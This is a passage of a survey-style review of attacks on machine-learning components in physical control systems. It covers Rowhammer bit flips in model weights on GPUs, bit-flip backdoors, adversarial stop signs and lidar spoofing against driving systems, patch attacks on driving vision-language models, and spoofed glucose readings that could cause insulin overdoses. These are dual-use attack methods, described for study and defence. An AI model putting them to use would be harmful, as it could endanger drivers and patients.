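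The model file may also contain program code. Spirito and Lamb's sample code loads a maintenance model from a Python "pickle" file, a format that can run code when opened. An attacker who tampered with such a file could take over the computer before the model makes any predictions.

Digital signatures protect against many of these changes. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the model file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The device uses the matching public key to check the signature and refuses a file that has changed. It should also check the version number, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old model with a valid signature and a known weakness.

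A signature shows who released a model, not whether it is safe, so every device will accept a backdoored model if the supplier unknowingly signs it. The signature check also fails if the attacker controls the software that performs it. Stuxnet hid its code from engineers who inspected an infected PLC, and a compromised controller could similarly report the hash of the original model while running a different one. The check therefore has to run on hardware or software that the attacker cannot change.

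Spirito and Lamb recommend encrypting model files and keeping offline copies of the weights, settings and training data. Engineers can compare the model with the offline copy and restore it if needed. Encryption hides the weights from a thief but does not always reveal that someone has altered the file. Spirito and Lamb rate the risk of attacks on models but give no measured results for them, so there is less evidence on these attacks than on poisoned data or memory faults.

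### Why one flipped bit can ruin a network

Attackers can also change weights in memory after the device has checked the file. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the charge leaks, so it needs refreshing many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and opening one row repeatedly in quick succession can drain enough charge from neighbouring rows to flip a bit before the next refresh. This attack, known as Rowhammer, needs only a program that runs on the same machine and reads memory in a certain pattern.

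Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, use the weight 0.15625 to show what a single flip can do. A computer stores it as $1.25\times2^{-3}$, with 8 bits for the exponent. The format adds 127 to the exponent, so −3 becomes 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111100, or 252, which stands for an exponent of 125. The weight is now

$$1.25\times2^{125}\approx 5.3\times10^{37}.$$

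With an input of 0.5, this weight used to add about 0.08 to its neuron's total, and it now adds about $2.7\times10^{37}$. The neuron's other inputs no longer matter, and the huge value can also swamp the following layers, so the network may give every input the same label. Flipping the last bit of the mantissa (the part that holds 1.25) would change the weight by only about 0.000000015.

Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers, flipping every bit in the small ones and a selection in the larger ones. In most of them, between 40% and 50% of the weights contained a bit that would cut accuracy by more than a tenth if flipped. Every network had at least one weight in which flipping a bit would cut the network's accuracy by over 90%. The vulnerable weights were usually positive, because many networks replace negative results with zero before passing them on. In a network that let negative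 values through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable.

Limiting the values inside a network helps protect it against bit flips. Capping each neuron's output at 6 reduced the vulnerable share of one network's weights from 47% to 3%. Storing weights with fewer bits reduced that share from about 50% to 1–2% in small digit classifiers. An 8-bit whole number can change by at most 128 steps when one bit flips, so if each step is worth 0.01, a weight of 0.20 might become −1.08, but never $10^{37}$. These changes often require retraining the model and do not stop an attacker who can flip several well-chosen bits.

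### Memory faults on graphics processors

The 2019 study flipped bits in software and simulated the attack on a shared server. Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which use a different type of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate GPU, an NVIDIA A6000, and found eight bits they could flip across four sections of its memory.

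They used these flips against five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The networks stored weights as 16-bit numbers. In this format, flipping the first exponent bit turns 0.15625 into 10,240. The table gives accuracy before the attack and the worst result of 50 attempts with each type of flip.

| Network | Before | After one exponent flip | After one mantissa flip |
|---|---|---|---|
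| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |
| Average | 71.26% | 0.08% | 71.24% |

Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. Each attempt hit a different weight, and it took eight attempts on average to eliminate over 99% of a network's accuracy.

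Any accuracy test run after the flip would catch such damage. In daily use, the failure might be less obvious, because an anomaly detector that labels everything "normal" looks healthy as long as the plant has no faults. Operators can check for this by regularly feeding the detector a recorded fault that it should detect.

The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights placed in a vulnerable part of memory. This can happen on a rented GPU shared by several customers, but a car's computer or a PLC does not normally run strangers' programs. Two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no bit flips. The attack also worked only with error-correcting memory turned off, as it is by default on GPUs like the A6000. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair a single wrong bit and detect two. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by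 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory.

Error correction was an effective defence against this attack in 2025, but it no longer is on some of these GPUs. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a stronger method that produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models with error correction off. Some flips were so close together that error correction could not have repaired them.

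With error correction on, an A6000 had about one detectable but uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program running on the GPU until someone reset the GPU. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the GPU is down for about 5.5 hours a day. During that time, a controller that depends on it would receive no labels and would need a fallback controller.

Three flips in the same small block are worse, because the memory's error correction may change them into another wrong value without raising an error. Lin and colleagues found one such case on the A6000 and used it to gain full control of the host computer, at which point an attacker no longer needs to alter the weights.

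The new method caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs tested or on those with other types of memory. The researchers recommend stronger error correction and memory that refreshes rows under attack. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### Backdoors made from memory faults

A network with 0.08% accuracy is useless to an attacker who wants to choose the label it outputs. *TBT* (2019) proposed flipping a small number of bits to plant a backdoor in a model already in use. Tol, Islam and colleagues carried out the first complete attack of this kind on real hardware in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021).

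Later designs needed fewer flips, and a 2025 design needed only one. But Roy, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) argued in *ROBBIN* that needing few flips does not make an attack reliable. Only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, or roughly 16 in a standard page of 32,768 bits, and their positions differ from chip to chip, so the bit the attacker wants to flip may not be one of them. Hammering also flips other bits, which can spoil the backdoor or ruin the network.

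Roy and colleagues first mapped which bits would flip on the target memory chip, then chose where in memory to place each part of the model so that the flips together produced a backdoor. On three memory chips and two small image classifiers, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. The attacker has to know the model's weights, run programs on the same machine, and influence where the model sits in memory. Mapping the chip takes time, so the method suits services that run the same model for long periods.

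Tests before installation cannot find this backdoor because it does not exist yet. The signature on the stored file remains valid because only the copy in memory has changed. Restarting the model from the clean file should remove the flips, and a program that regularly recalculates the hash of the weights in memory should detect them. To prevent harm, the interval between checks has to be shorter than the time to hazard. Checking once a minute would be enough for the tank that takes 15 minutes to overflow, but not for a car that has half a second to brake.

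### Why not command the actuators directly?

An attacker who can rewrite a model may also be able to open a valve or stop a pump, which is simpler and more predictable. The Idaho experiments support this objection for an insider, because false data about a feedwater valve's position could trip the reactor in the same testbed during steady operation, without any change to a model. Spirito and Lamb considered such attacks easier and more dangerous than attacks on models.

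An attacker who could send harmful commands directly might still change the model, partly for stealth. A strange command from an unknown computer may appear in a log, whereas a command based on a wrong label comes from the usual controller. This advantage is limited, since Stuxnet gave harmful commands directly and still hid them from operators.

A backdoor can also outlast the attacker's access. A contractor loses the connection to the plant when the outage ends, but a trigger could still work months later if nobody has retrained or replaced the model. The attacker must still present the trigger, which is easy for a driver in the next lane and much harder for someone outside a reactor.

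The objection is weakest when the attacker works at a supplier or on a shared server. A person who trains models for a manufacturer may have no access to customers' actuators except through the labels. If the manufacturer installs the same model in thousands of cars or hundreds of plants, one change reaches all of them, and every copy has a valid signature. None of these experiments tested an attack on that scale, but the attacker would not need to break into any car or plant.

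## Whether a wrong label causes a driving accident, 2019–2026

Deceptive inputs or tampering can make a car's model produce a wrong label, but other software processes that label before it affects the brakes. The early road-sign studies tested only whether the label was wrong. When researchers tested the best-known stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system in simulation, the car stopped at the sign every time. Attacks designed around the whole car were much more successful, and it was easier to make the software accept a false sign than miss a real one.

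### From one frame to the brakes

A car's camera may deliver 20 frames a second, and the detector labels each one separately. A tracker then links detections of the same object across frames. It typically confirms an object after a few consecutive detections and drops it only after several consecutive misses. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, confirms after four detections and drops after six misses, while one research tracker waits for 40 misses. The planner works with confirmed objects. If one is a stop sign, the planner plans a stop, and the controller applies the brakes.

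The distance the car needs in order to stop depends on its speed $v$ and its deceleration $a$:

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h), 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. If the classifier first labels a stop sign correctly at a shorter distance, the car can't stop in time. An attacker who wants the car to run the sign must therefore ensure that the tracker has no confirmed sign when the car reaches its braking distance. Missed detections farther away don't help the attacker if the tracker still confirms the sign in time.

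Suppose a detector still recognises an altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car captures about seven frames in that stretch. If frames are independent, the chance that the detector recognises the sign in all of the first four is 0.904⁴, or 67%. Once the tracker has confirmed the sign, it loses it only after six misses in a row, which has a probability of less than one in a million.

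### Fooled detectors, but no missed stops

Ningfei Wang and four colleagues measured the 90.4% figure in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), where they tested three published attacks. The first, RP2, adapted Eykholt and colleagues' stickers to detectors. The other two were SIB, from 2019, and FTE, from 2022.

The researchers printed full-size altered signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m. They divided this range into nine bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band, using at least 400 frames per measurement. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in SVL, a driving simulator. The simulator supplied perfect detections, and the researchers deleted some at random to match the measured rates. The rest of the driving system consisted of a tracker, Apollo's planner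 and the speed controller from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

The detectors missed the altered signs in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine bands. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and no attack made it cross the stop line.

The average success rate of 71.2% for RP2 against the detector YOLO v2 also overstates the stickers' effect. YOLO v2 never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 m, but the average counts its misses in those five distance bands as successful attacks. Within 20 m, it missed the altered sign in about 35% of frames. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

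### An attack designed around braking distance

The same study then redesigned the attacks. Attackers usually optimise a pattern over many sizes at which the sign might appear in the image, and earlier designs treated all sizes as equally likely. But a sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ has a width of $s=Lf/D$ in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. For a car that starts at distance $D_0$ and drives at speed $v$ with $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames before the sign reaches size $s$ is

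$$F=\left(D_0-\frac{Lf}{s}\right)\frac{\eta}{v},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}.$$

The car sees a sign about 30 pixels wide four times as often as one about 60 pixels wide. The researchers weighted the sizes by how often the car sees them and included only those seen at relevant distances, from the greatest distance at which the detector can find a normal sign down to the braking distance.

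| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Violations, original | Frames missed, redesigned | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The table leaves out speeds at which the car also ran past the unaltered sign. The 10% result needed an additional change to the pattern. On average, violations rose from zero to about 70%, although the share of missed frames rose only from 55% to 74%. Weighting the sizes alone produced violations in 20% of runs, and limiting the range produced them in 28%. The share of missed frames is a poor guide to what the car will do, because the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 fooled the detector less often than the original attack on YOLO v2 but made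 the car run the sign far more often.

### Limits of the simulation

Even with no violations in ten runs at that speed, the true violation rate could be as high as about 26%. The simulation also deleted detections independently, whereas a real detector that misses a sign in one frame will often miss it in the next, because consecutive frames are similar. Such clustered misses make it easier to prevent the car from tracking a sign. The attackers knew the detector's internals, which favours the attack. The car used only a camera.

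The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. In further tests of the original FTE attack at 35 mph, braking at 6 m/s² again prevented every violation. At 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. The car needs 36 m to stop at that deceleration, so the detector has to recognise the sign while it still looks small.

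The finding does not hold for pedestrians either. The researchers also simulated a pedestrian in a T-shirt printed with a pattern that hides its wearer from detectors. The published pattern led to a collision in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. With YOLO v5 as the detector, the published pattern caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 60% of runs at 35 mph.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the redesigned stop-sign attack to test a defence that keeps generating slightly different versions of the detector, so that no single pattern works against all of them. On a small vehicle computer, one detector processed 66.9 frames a second, but ten running together processed 5.4. At that slower rate, a car moving at 40 km/h would travel about 2 m between frames, and roughly 8 m while a tracker collected the four detections it needs. One version of the defence therefore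 runs a single detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears, and only then switches on the others. In simulation, the car with this defence stopped safely at the altered sign. An attack that hides the sign from the start may not activate the other detectors, because the car must first have detected the sign.

### Four production cars

Carmakers do not publish their sign-recognition software, so an outside attacker has to design a pattern using a substitute model and hope that it also works on the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such patterns on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They drove each car past printed signs on the roof of a parking structure, at 5 mph in bright afternoon sun, and checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display.

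Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, making five functions in all. The researchers tried the same three attacks on each function, preparing each attack on two substitute models. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, but no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function.

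The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers. The reported rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. FTE failed on every car despite a reported transfer rate of 89.8%, while RP2, with a rate of 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the code, so some failures may reflect differences from the originals.

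Three runs give little information about any single combination, since three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The overall result of 84 failures in 90 runs is much firmer. At 5 mph, the cars also had far more time to read each sign than they would on the road, which makes hiding one harder. The test covered only what the cars displayed. A driver who saw the real sign could still brake, and the experiment did not show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

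### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues investigated why so many attacks failed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, because they had stored its type and position and kept them until they passed that position. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within three seconds.

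With such a memory, a single successful detection is enough to defeat an attack that hides a sign. Suppose the car has $m$ separate opportunities to detect and store a sign as it approaches, and the attacker succeeds with probability $p_i$ at opportunity $i$. If the opportunities are independent,

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i,\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i).$$

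An attacker needs only one success to make the car store a false sign, but must succeed every time to hide a real one. Over 20 opportunities, a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time gives a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of hiding it throughout. A 10% chance of showing a false sign each time gives a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Real opportunities are not independent. Consecutive frames show almost the same pattern in the same light, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the 20 opportunities form groups, and all the opportunities within a group share one outcome, the results change as follows.

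| Independent groups | Sign stays hidden (90% each) | False sign appears (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Correlation thus makes hiding signs easier and faking them harder. But if both attacks are equally likely to succeed at each opportunity, hiding is never easier than faking, however strong the correlation, because hiding must succeed every time and faking needs to succeed only once.

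Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to measured detection rates, which vary with distance. The overall success of a hiding attack depends most on the distance at which it works least well. RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, so its calculated overall success was 6.6%. SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many frames as its false-sign attack, but when the calculation allowed for memory, the success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for the false sign.

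These percentages are rough because nobody outside the manufacturers knows how long a car needs to store a sign. The experiments showed only that one second is enough, so the researchers averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, a car would have between 2 and 45 chances to store the sign over the last 30 m. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time, its overall success rate would fall from 79% to about 1% as the number of chances increased.

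Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while a car with it was fooled every time by two of them. Wang and colleagues call memory only "one potential major factor". Differences between the carmakers' models and the substitute models probably also matter.

### False signs that stop a car

A later experiment confirmed that production cars readily treat false signs as real. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to produce pictures that detectors identify as road signs but most people do not. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought they saw a genuine sign.

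The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each set-up. They moved the car and cleared its memory between runs so that a success in one run could not carry over to the next. In 97% of runs, the display showed a sign that did not exist, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing.

A car may need to detect a sign only once to display it, but to brake for it, the car must detect it early and for long enough. In a simulation of a driving system that responds to stop signs, the new pictures caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while older false signs caused none. The detector recognised the older signs only from close up, which left too little time to affect the car's decisions. In a separate outdoor test, it recognised one of the older signs from about 15 m and the new picture from as far as 30 m. Whether an unnecessary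 stop causes an accident depends on the traffic behind, which the simulation did not measure.

### Laser sensors and combined sensors

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, both to detect obstacles and to locate themselves by matching laser scans to a stored map, often to within centimetres. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attacker who picks a place where this matching is fragile and fires laser pulses at the sensor to overwrite part of the scan. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 m with all three popular matching algorithms tried. That is wider than a typical lane, so a planner that relied on the estimate could steer into oncoming traffic even if every object were labelled correctly.

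Such attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets and building interiors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made them work there by moving the false points over time in a pattern that misleads the matching. The paper also offered a defence that needs no new hardware. A car's inertial sensors measure its acceleration and rotation, which a laser cannot alter. If the lidar shows a movement that these sensors did not measure, the software can detect the attack and limit the position error.

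Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors instead of a laser to make objects appear in or vanish from the lidar's view. They measured the effect in controlled outdoor experiments, then showed that it disrupted object detection in Autoware and triggered hazardous driving.

Tracking can make false objects more dangerous, although it protected the simulated car from hidden stop signs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tracker can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. If a tracker drops an object only after 40 missed frames, a false object confirmed in four frames would stay tracked for another two seconds at 20 frames a second.

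Combining sensors (fusion) may remove such errors, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 90% of the time and the lidar 50% of the time, independently. If the car reacts whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding an obstacle requires fooling both, which works 45% of the time, while inventing an obstacle requires fooling either, which works 95% of the time. If the car reacts only when both sensors agree, the figures are reversed. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, an error passes through fusion only if it dominates the combined estimate, and whether it does depends on the system.

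Real attacks on two sensors need not be independent, since Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that a single physical object can evade both a camera and lidar. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* therefore treats cross-checking between sensors as an obstacle for attackers, not a complete defence. Cars often have no second sensor for reading road signs. Wang and colleagues found official descriptions that mentioned only a camera for 12 of the 13 car brands known to offer sign recognition.

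### Driving models without separate labels

Some newer systems replace the chain of detector, tracker and planner with a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. These end-to-end planners have no separate "stop sign" label for an attacker to change or for a tracker to correct. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patches against four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

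On one recorded drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners, DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense, and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These rates would fit increases from two to four collisions and from one to three in twelve cases, so a few scenes may account for the whole increase. Across all the drives, DiffusionDrive's rate of dangerously close calls rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, while GTRS-Dense's collision rate was at most 3.7%.

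The study's measure of "attack success" was much less informative. The optimised patch scored 100% against all four planners, even though most cases ended without a collision. Against one planner, a randomly textured patch also scored 100% without changing the collision rate.

Other systems use vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in words. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) placed patches on simulated advertising displays and measured how often such a model recommended a chosen unsafe action. The study sampled a frame every half second from about 30 m away, which gave 8 to 12 frames per approach, and its statistics accounted for the similarity of frames from the same approach. The results measure component-level success, not the car's behavior. If a model recommends accelerating in half the frames, the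 effect on the car depends on whether those frames are consecutive and on how the controller handles conflicting recommendations.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that write out their reasoning before they act, using a closed-loop simulation in which the models' decisions moved the car. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions. One model, Alpamayo 1.5, resisted the attacks better than others but often left the road even without one. When the car's path was already unstable, an attack could hide one failure while causing or shifting another. The size of the error in the planned path is therefore not enough to judge the danger, and the attacker's contribution is hard to measure when the model already drives badly.

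All of these collisions were simulated. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends treating simulation, tests with real hardware connected to a simulator, and physical trials as separate kinds of evidence, since short simulated runs can hide delays, worn sensors and human intervention.

### How far a system can drift unnoticed

Experiments on particular cars cannot show which other controlled processes are at risk. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) addresses that question mathematically. It assumes an attacker who controls the camera images and the other sensor readings, knows how the process behaves, and wants to push it far off course without triggering any possible anomaly detector.

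The idea resembles the false meter readings that Liu, Ning and Reiter had added to a power grid, except that the error now grows over time. Let $x_t$ be the true state of the process and $u_t$ the controller's action. For a linear process, leaving out noise,

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t.$$

The attacker chooses a tiny hidden error $s_0$ and lets it develop as the process would without any control, so that $s_{t+1}=As_t$. At each step, the controller receives the image and readings that it would get if the state were $x_t-s_t$. Subtracting the two equations gives

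$$x_{t+1}-s_{t+1}=A(x_t-s_t)+Bu_t.$$

The false state thus obeys the same equation as an unattacked process. The controller keeps the false state near its target, and the detector registers normal operation. The true state differs from the false one by $s_t$, so the damage depends on how $s_t$ grows. The first two rows of the table follow from the values in the paper, and the other two are simple comparisons.

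| Process | Hidden error without control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Upright pendulum, 0.3 m long | Grows about 36-fold each second | An error of 0.001 radians reaches 0.5 (about 29°) in under two seconds |
| Car in its lane at 25 m/s | Heading error of 0.001 radians moves the car 2.5 cm sideways each second | A car with 0.9 m to spare crosses the line after about 36 seconds |
| Tank with fixed inflow and outflow | Stays the same | The level remains wrong by the initial error |
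| Process that settles by itself | Shrinks | The error disappears |

The processes most at risk are those that are unstable without a controller. A good controller makes the attack harder to detect because it quickly removes the small disturbance the attacker causes at the start. In 1,000 simulated lane-keeping runs, two standard detectors raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it.

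The paper's general theorem, which also covers non-linear processes and learned controllers, guarantees this only under certain conditions, and the paper's two examples do not clearly meet them. For the car, one product must be below 0.032. Khazraei and colleagues give it as 0.0106, but the values they list (0.23 × 0.25 × 0.556) multiply to about 0.032, right at the limit. For the pendulum, the limit is 0.057, and one term alone exceeds it (0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066). The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the attacks worked in simulation, so the examples still demonstrate the attack even though the theorem does not clearly cover them.

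The reverse claim, that a process which settles by itself is safe, has less support. Khazraei and colleagues say that it can be proved but do not prove it. It may also fail if an attacker keeps renewing the error. If a process keeps a fraction $a$ of any error from one step to the next, adding a small amount $d$ at every step raises the error towards a limit of $d/(1-a)$. This is ten times $d$ when $a$ is 0.9 and a hundred times $d$ when it is 0.99. In a process that settles slowly, that limit may be too high for safety. A detector that adds up small deviations might notice the repeated additions.

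The attacker also needs far more access than a sticker or laser attack requires. Khazraei and colleagues doubt that physical spoofing could produce the required images, and expect the attacker to change the camera's firmware or intercept its connection to the controller. The attacker has to shift all the sensor readings together. If the lane-keeping car had one position sensor that the attacker could not alter, that sensor's reading would differ from the camera's by 25 cm after ten seconds.

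## Wrong readings and wrong doses in medical devices, 2020–2026

An insulin pump acts on a slower process than a car's brakes do, but it cannot take insulin back out of the body after a wrong dose. Insulin takes up to six hours to act fully. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlucOS* that an overdose can kill within hours and a lack of insulin within days.

### The glucose loop

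People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose from the blood. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone app. The app passes the reading, along with recent meals and insulin doses, to a learned model that forecasts the glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app calculates a dose from the forecast, and the patient injects it or a pump delivers it. The insulin lowers glucose over the next few hours, and later readings show the effect.

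Glucose forecasts help because insulin acts slowly, so a dose given only after glucose rises comes late. This delay also makes errors hard to correct, because when an accurate reading shows glucose falling too far, some of the excess insulin has yet to act.

### Making low glucose look high

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, University of British Columbia, 2024) tests attacks on models that forecast blood glucose. Its example is DreaMed Advisor Pro, an app that recommends insulin doses. The app's maker keeps the model secret, so the researchers used a published LSTM network as a stand-in. They used eight weeks of data on six people with type 1 diabetes from OhioT1DM, a public dataset, and attacked one model for each patient and one trained on all six. Without an attack, the average forecasting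 error (root mean square) was about 18.3 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

The simulated attacker had broken into the wireless link between sensor and phone. The attacker could read the patient's meals and insulin doses on the phone but could change only the glucose readings, and did not know the model's internals. An attack succeeded if the model forecast high glucose when the patient's level was normal or low. "High" meant above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal.

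| True level | Situation | Success, most resistant patient | Success, most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

### Would a simple formula have failed too?

These success rates are little evidence of any special weakness in neural networks. Every false reading had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL for fasting patients, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal, so the false readings were themselves high. A forecast that repeated the latest false reading would have been wrong almost every time, and the network was wrong less often than that for some patients.

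A plain dosing formula would also have failed. A common one divides the gap between the reading and a target by the amount that one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Let $G$ be the true glucose level, $b$ the amount the attacker adds, $G^*$ the target and $S$ the fall per unit. The dose is

$$D=\frac{G+b-G^*}{S},$$

and it lowers the true level to

$$G-SD=G^*-b.$$

The patient's glucose ends up below the target by the amount the attacker added to the reading. Suppose the true level and the target are both 100 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, and the attacker raises the sensor reading to 160. The formula then gives a dose of 1.5 units, which would lower the patient's glucose to 40, below the 70 at which hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) begins. Real calculations also subtract insulin that is still active, and food or the body's own glucose would reduce the drop.

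An attacker therefore does not need a neural network to cause an overdose. *KnowSafe* (2023) includes this kind of added bias among the faults and attacks in its 17,640 simulations of insulin controllers with 20 virtual patients.

A learned model could still add its own risk if small, well-chosen changes to a series of readings moved its forecast much more than a formula's answer. It could also reduce the risk, because a network that takes the last few hours of readings as input may give less weight to one odd reading. *ReLUSyn* (2021) describes an attack on a network that sets the dose directly from the last 37 pairs of glucose and insulin values. The right output is nearly always zero, and the attacker looks for changes that make the network repeatedly output a dose just under the permitted maximum. To measure how the learned model changes the risk, researchers would have to give the same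 false readings to a network and a formula and compare the doses. Elnawawy and colleagues did not do this.

The researchers did not test a commercial product, a pump or a patient. They altered recorded data, so a wrong forecast did not lead to an insulin dose, and the next reading could not reflect one. They inferred the "potentially fatal insulin overdose" from forecasting errors, and they knew of no real attack on a glucose management system.

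Their loop, in which a neural network controlled the pump, also went beyond the products on sale. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) write that automated insulin systems on the market did not use machine learning, although some used model-predictive control, which plans doses with a mathematical model. *GlucoAgent* (2026) notes that commercial pumps adjust insulin automatically using glucose forecasts, but such forecasts need not come from a neural network. A network with good average accuracy could still be unsafe for this job. *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026), a public benchmark for glucose forecasting, includes a warning that it does not evaluate safety or robustness in actual use.

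### Twenty authorised devices

By late 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 521 medical devices that use machine learning. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 of them, from 13 of the FDA's 15 medical fields. They found too little information on dental and blood-disease devices to include any.

They judged that wrong outputs from eight of the devices could be fatal and that wrong outputs from two others could blind patients. For the remaining ten, the worst case was a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Their stated criterion for "fatal" was an emergency in which no expert has time to check the output, but they applied it inconsistently, since the eight include two cancer tests that doctors do not use in emergencies.

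Thirteen of the devices took data from other companies' equipment, and for nine of these the researchers found published weaknesses in compatible equipment. For example, IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and one compatible camera came with a Windows 7 computer that had known security flaws. The maker of IDx-DR had assessed its own software but not the camera. For the three diabetes products in the survey, the researchers found no known weakness in the sensors and pointed instead to Bluetooth and internet connections.

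For 11 of the 20 devices, the researchers listed no risk assessment guideline that the maker had followed. They relied mainly on the summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA, which may omit assessments that the makers did. Mitra and colleagues later reported that the summaries for over 65% of learning-based devices contained no security assessment or an inadequate one. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, but recent summaries do so more often.

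The survey matched devices with attacks from the research literature but did not test those attacks on the devices. The researchers guessed the type of model in six cases, and even some entries they had not marked as guesses later changed. For example, the 2024 survey lists a neural network for BrainScope, which assesses brain injuries, while Mitra and colleagues list a much simpler logistic regression. The finding that 11 of 15 devices were open to false data is therefore a reason to test those devices, but it does not show that an attack would work.

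### When a person could notice

The danger of a wrong output depends partly on whether someone checks it before it affects the patient. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on how to assess their risks (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's two measures of risk, which are how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. An automatic pump would rank higher on independence than an app that advises a doctor, even if both made the same error about the same patient.

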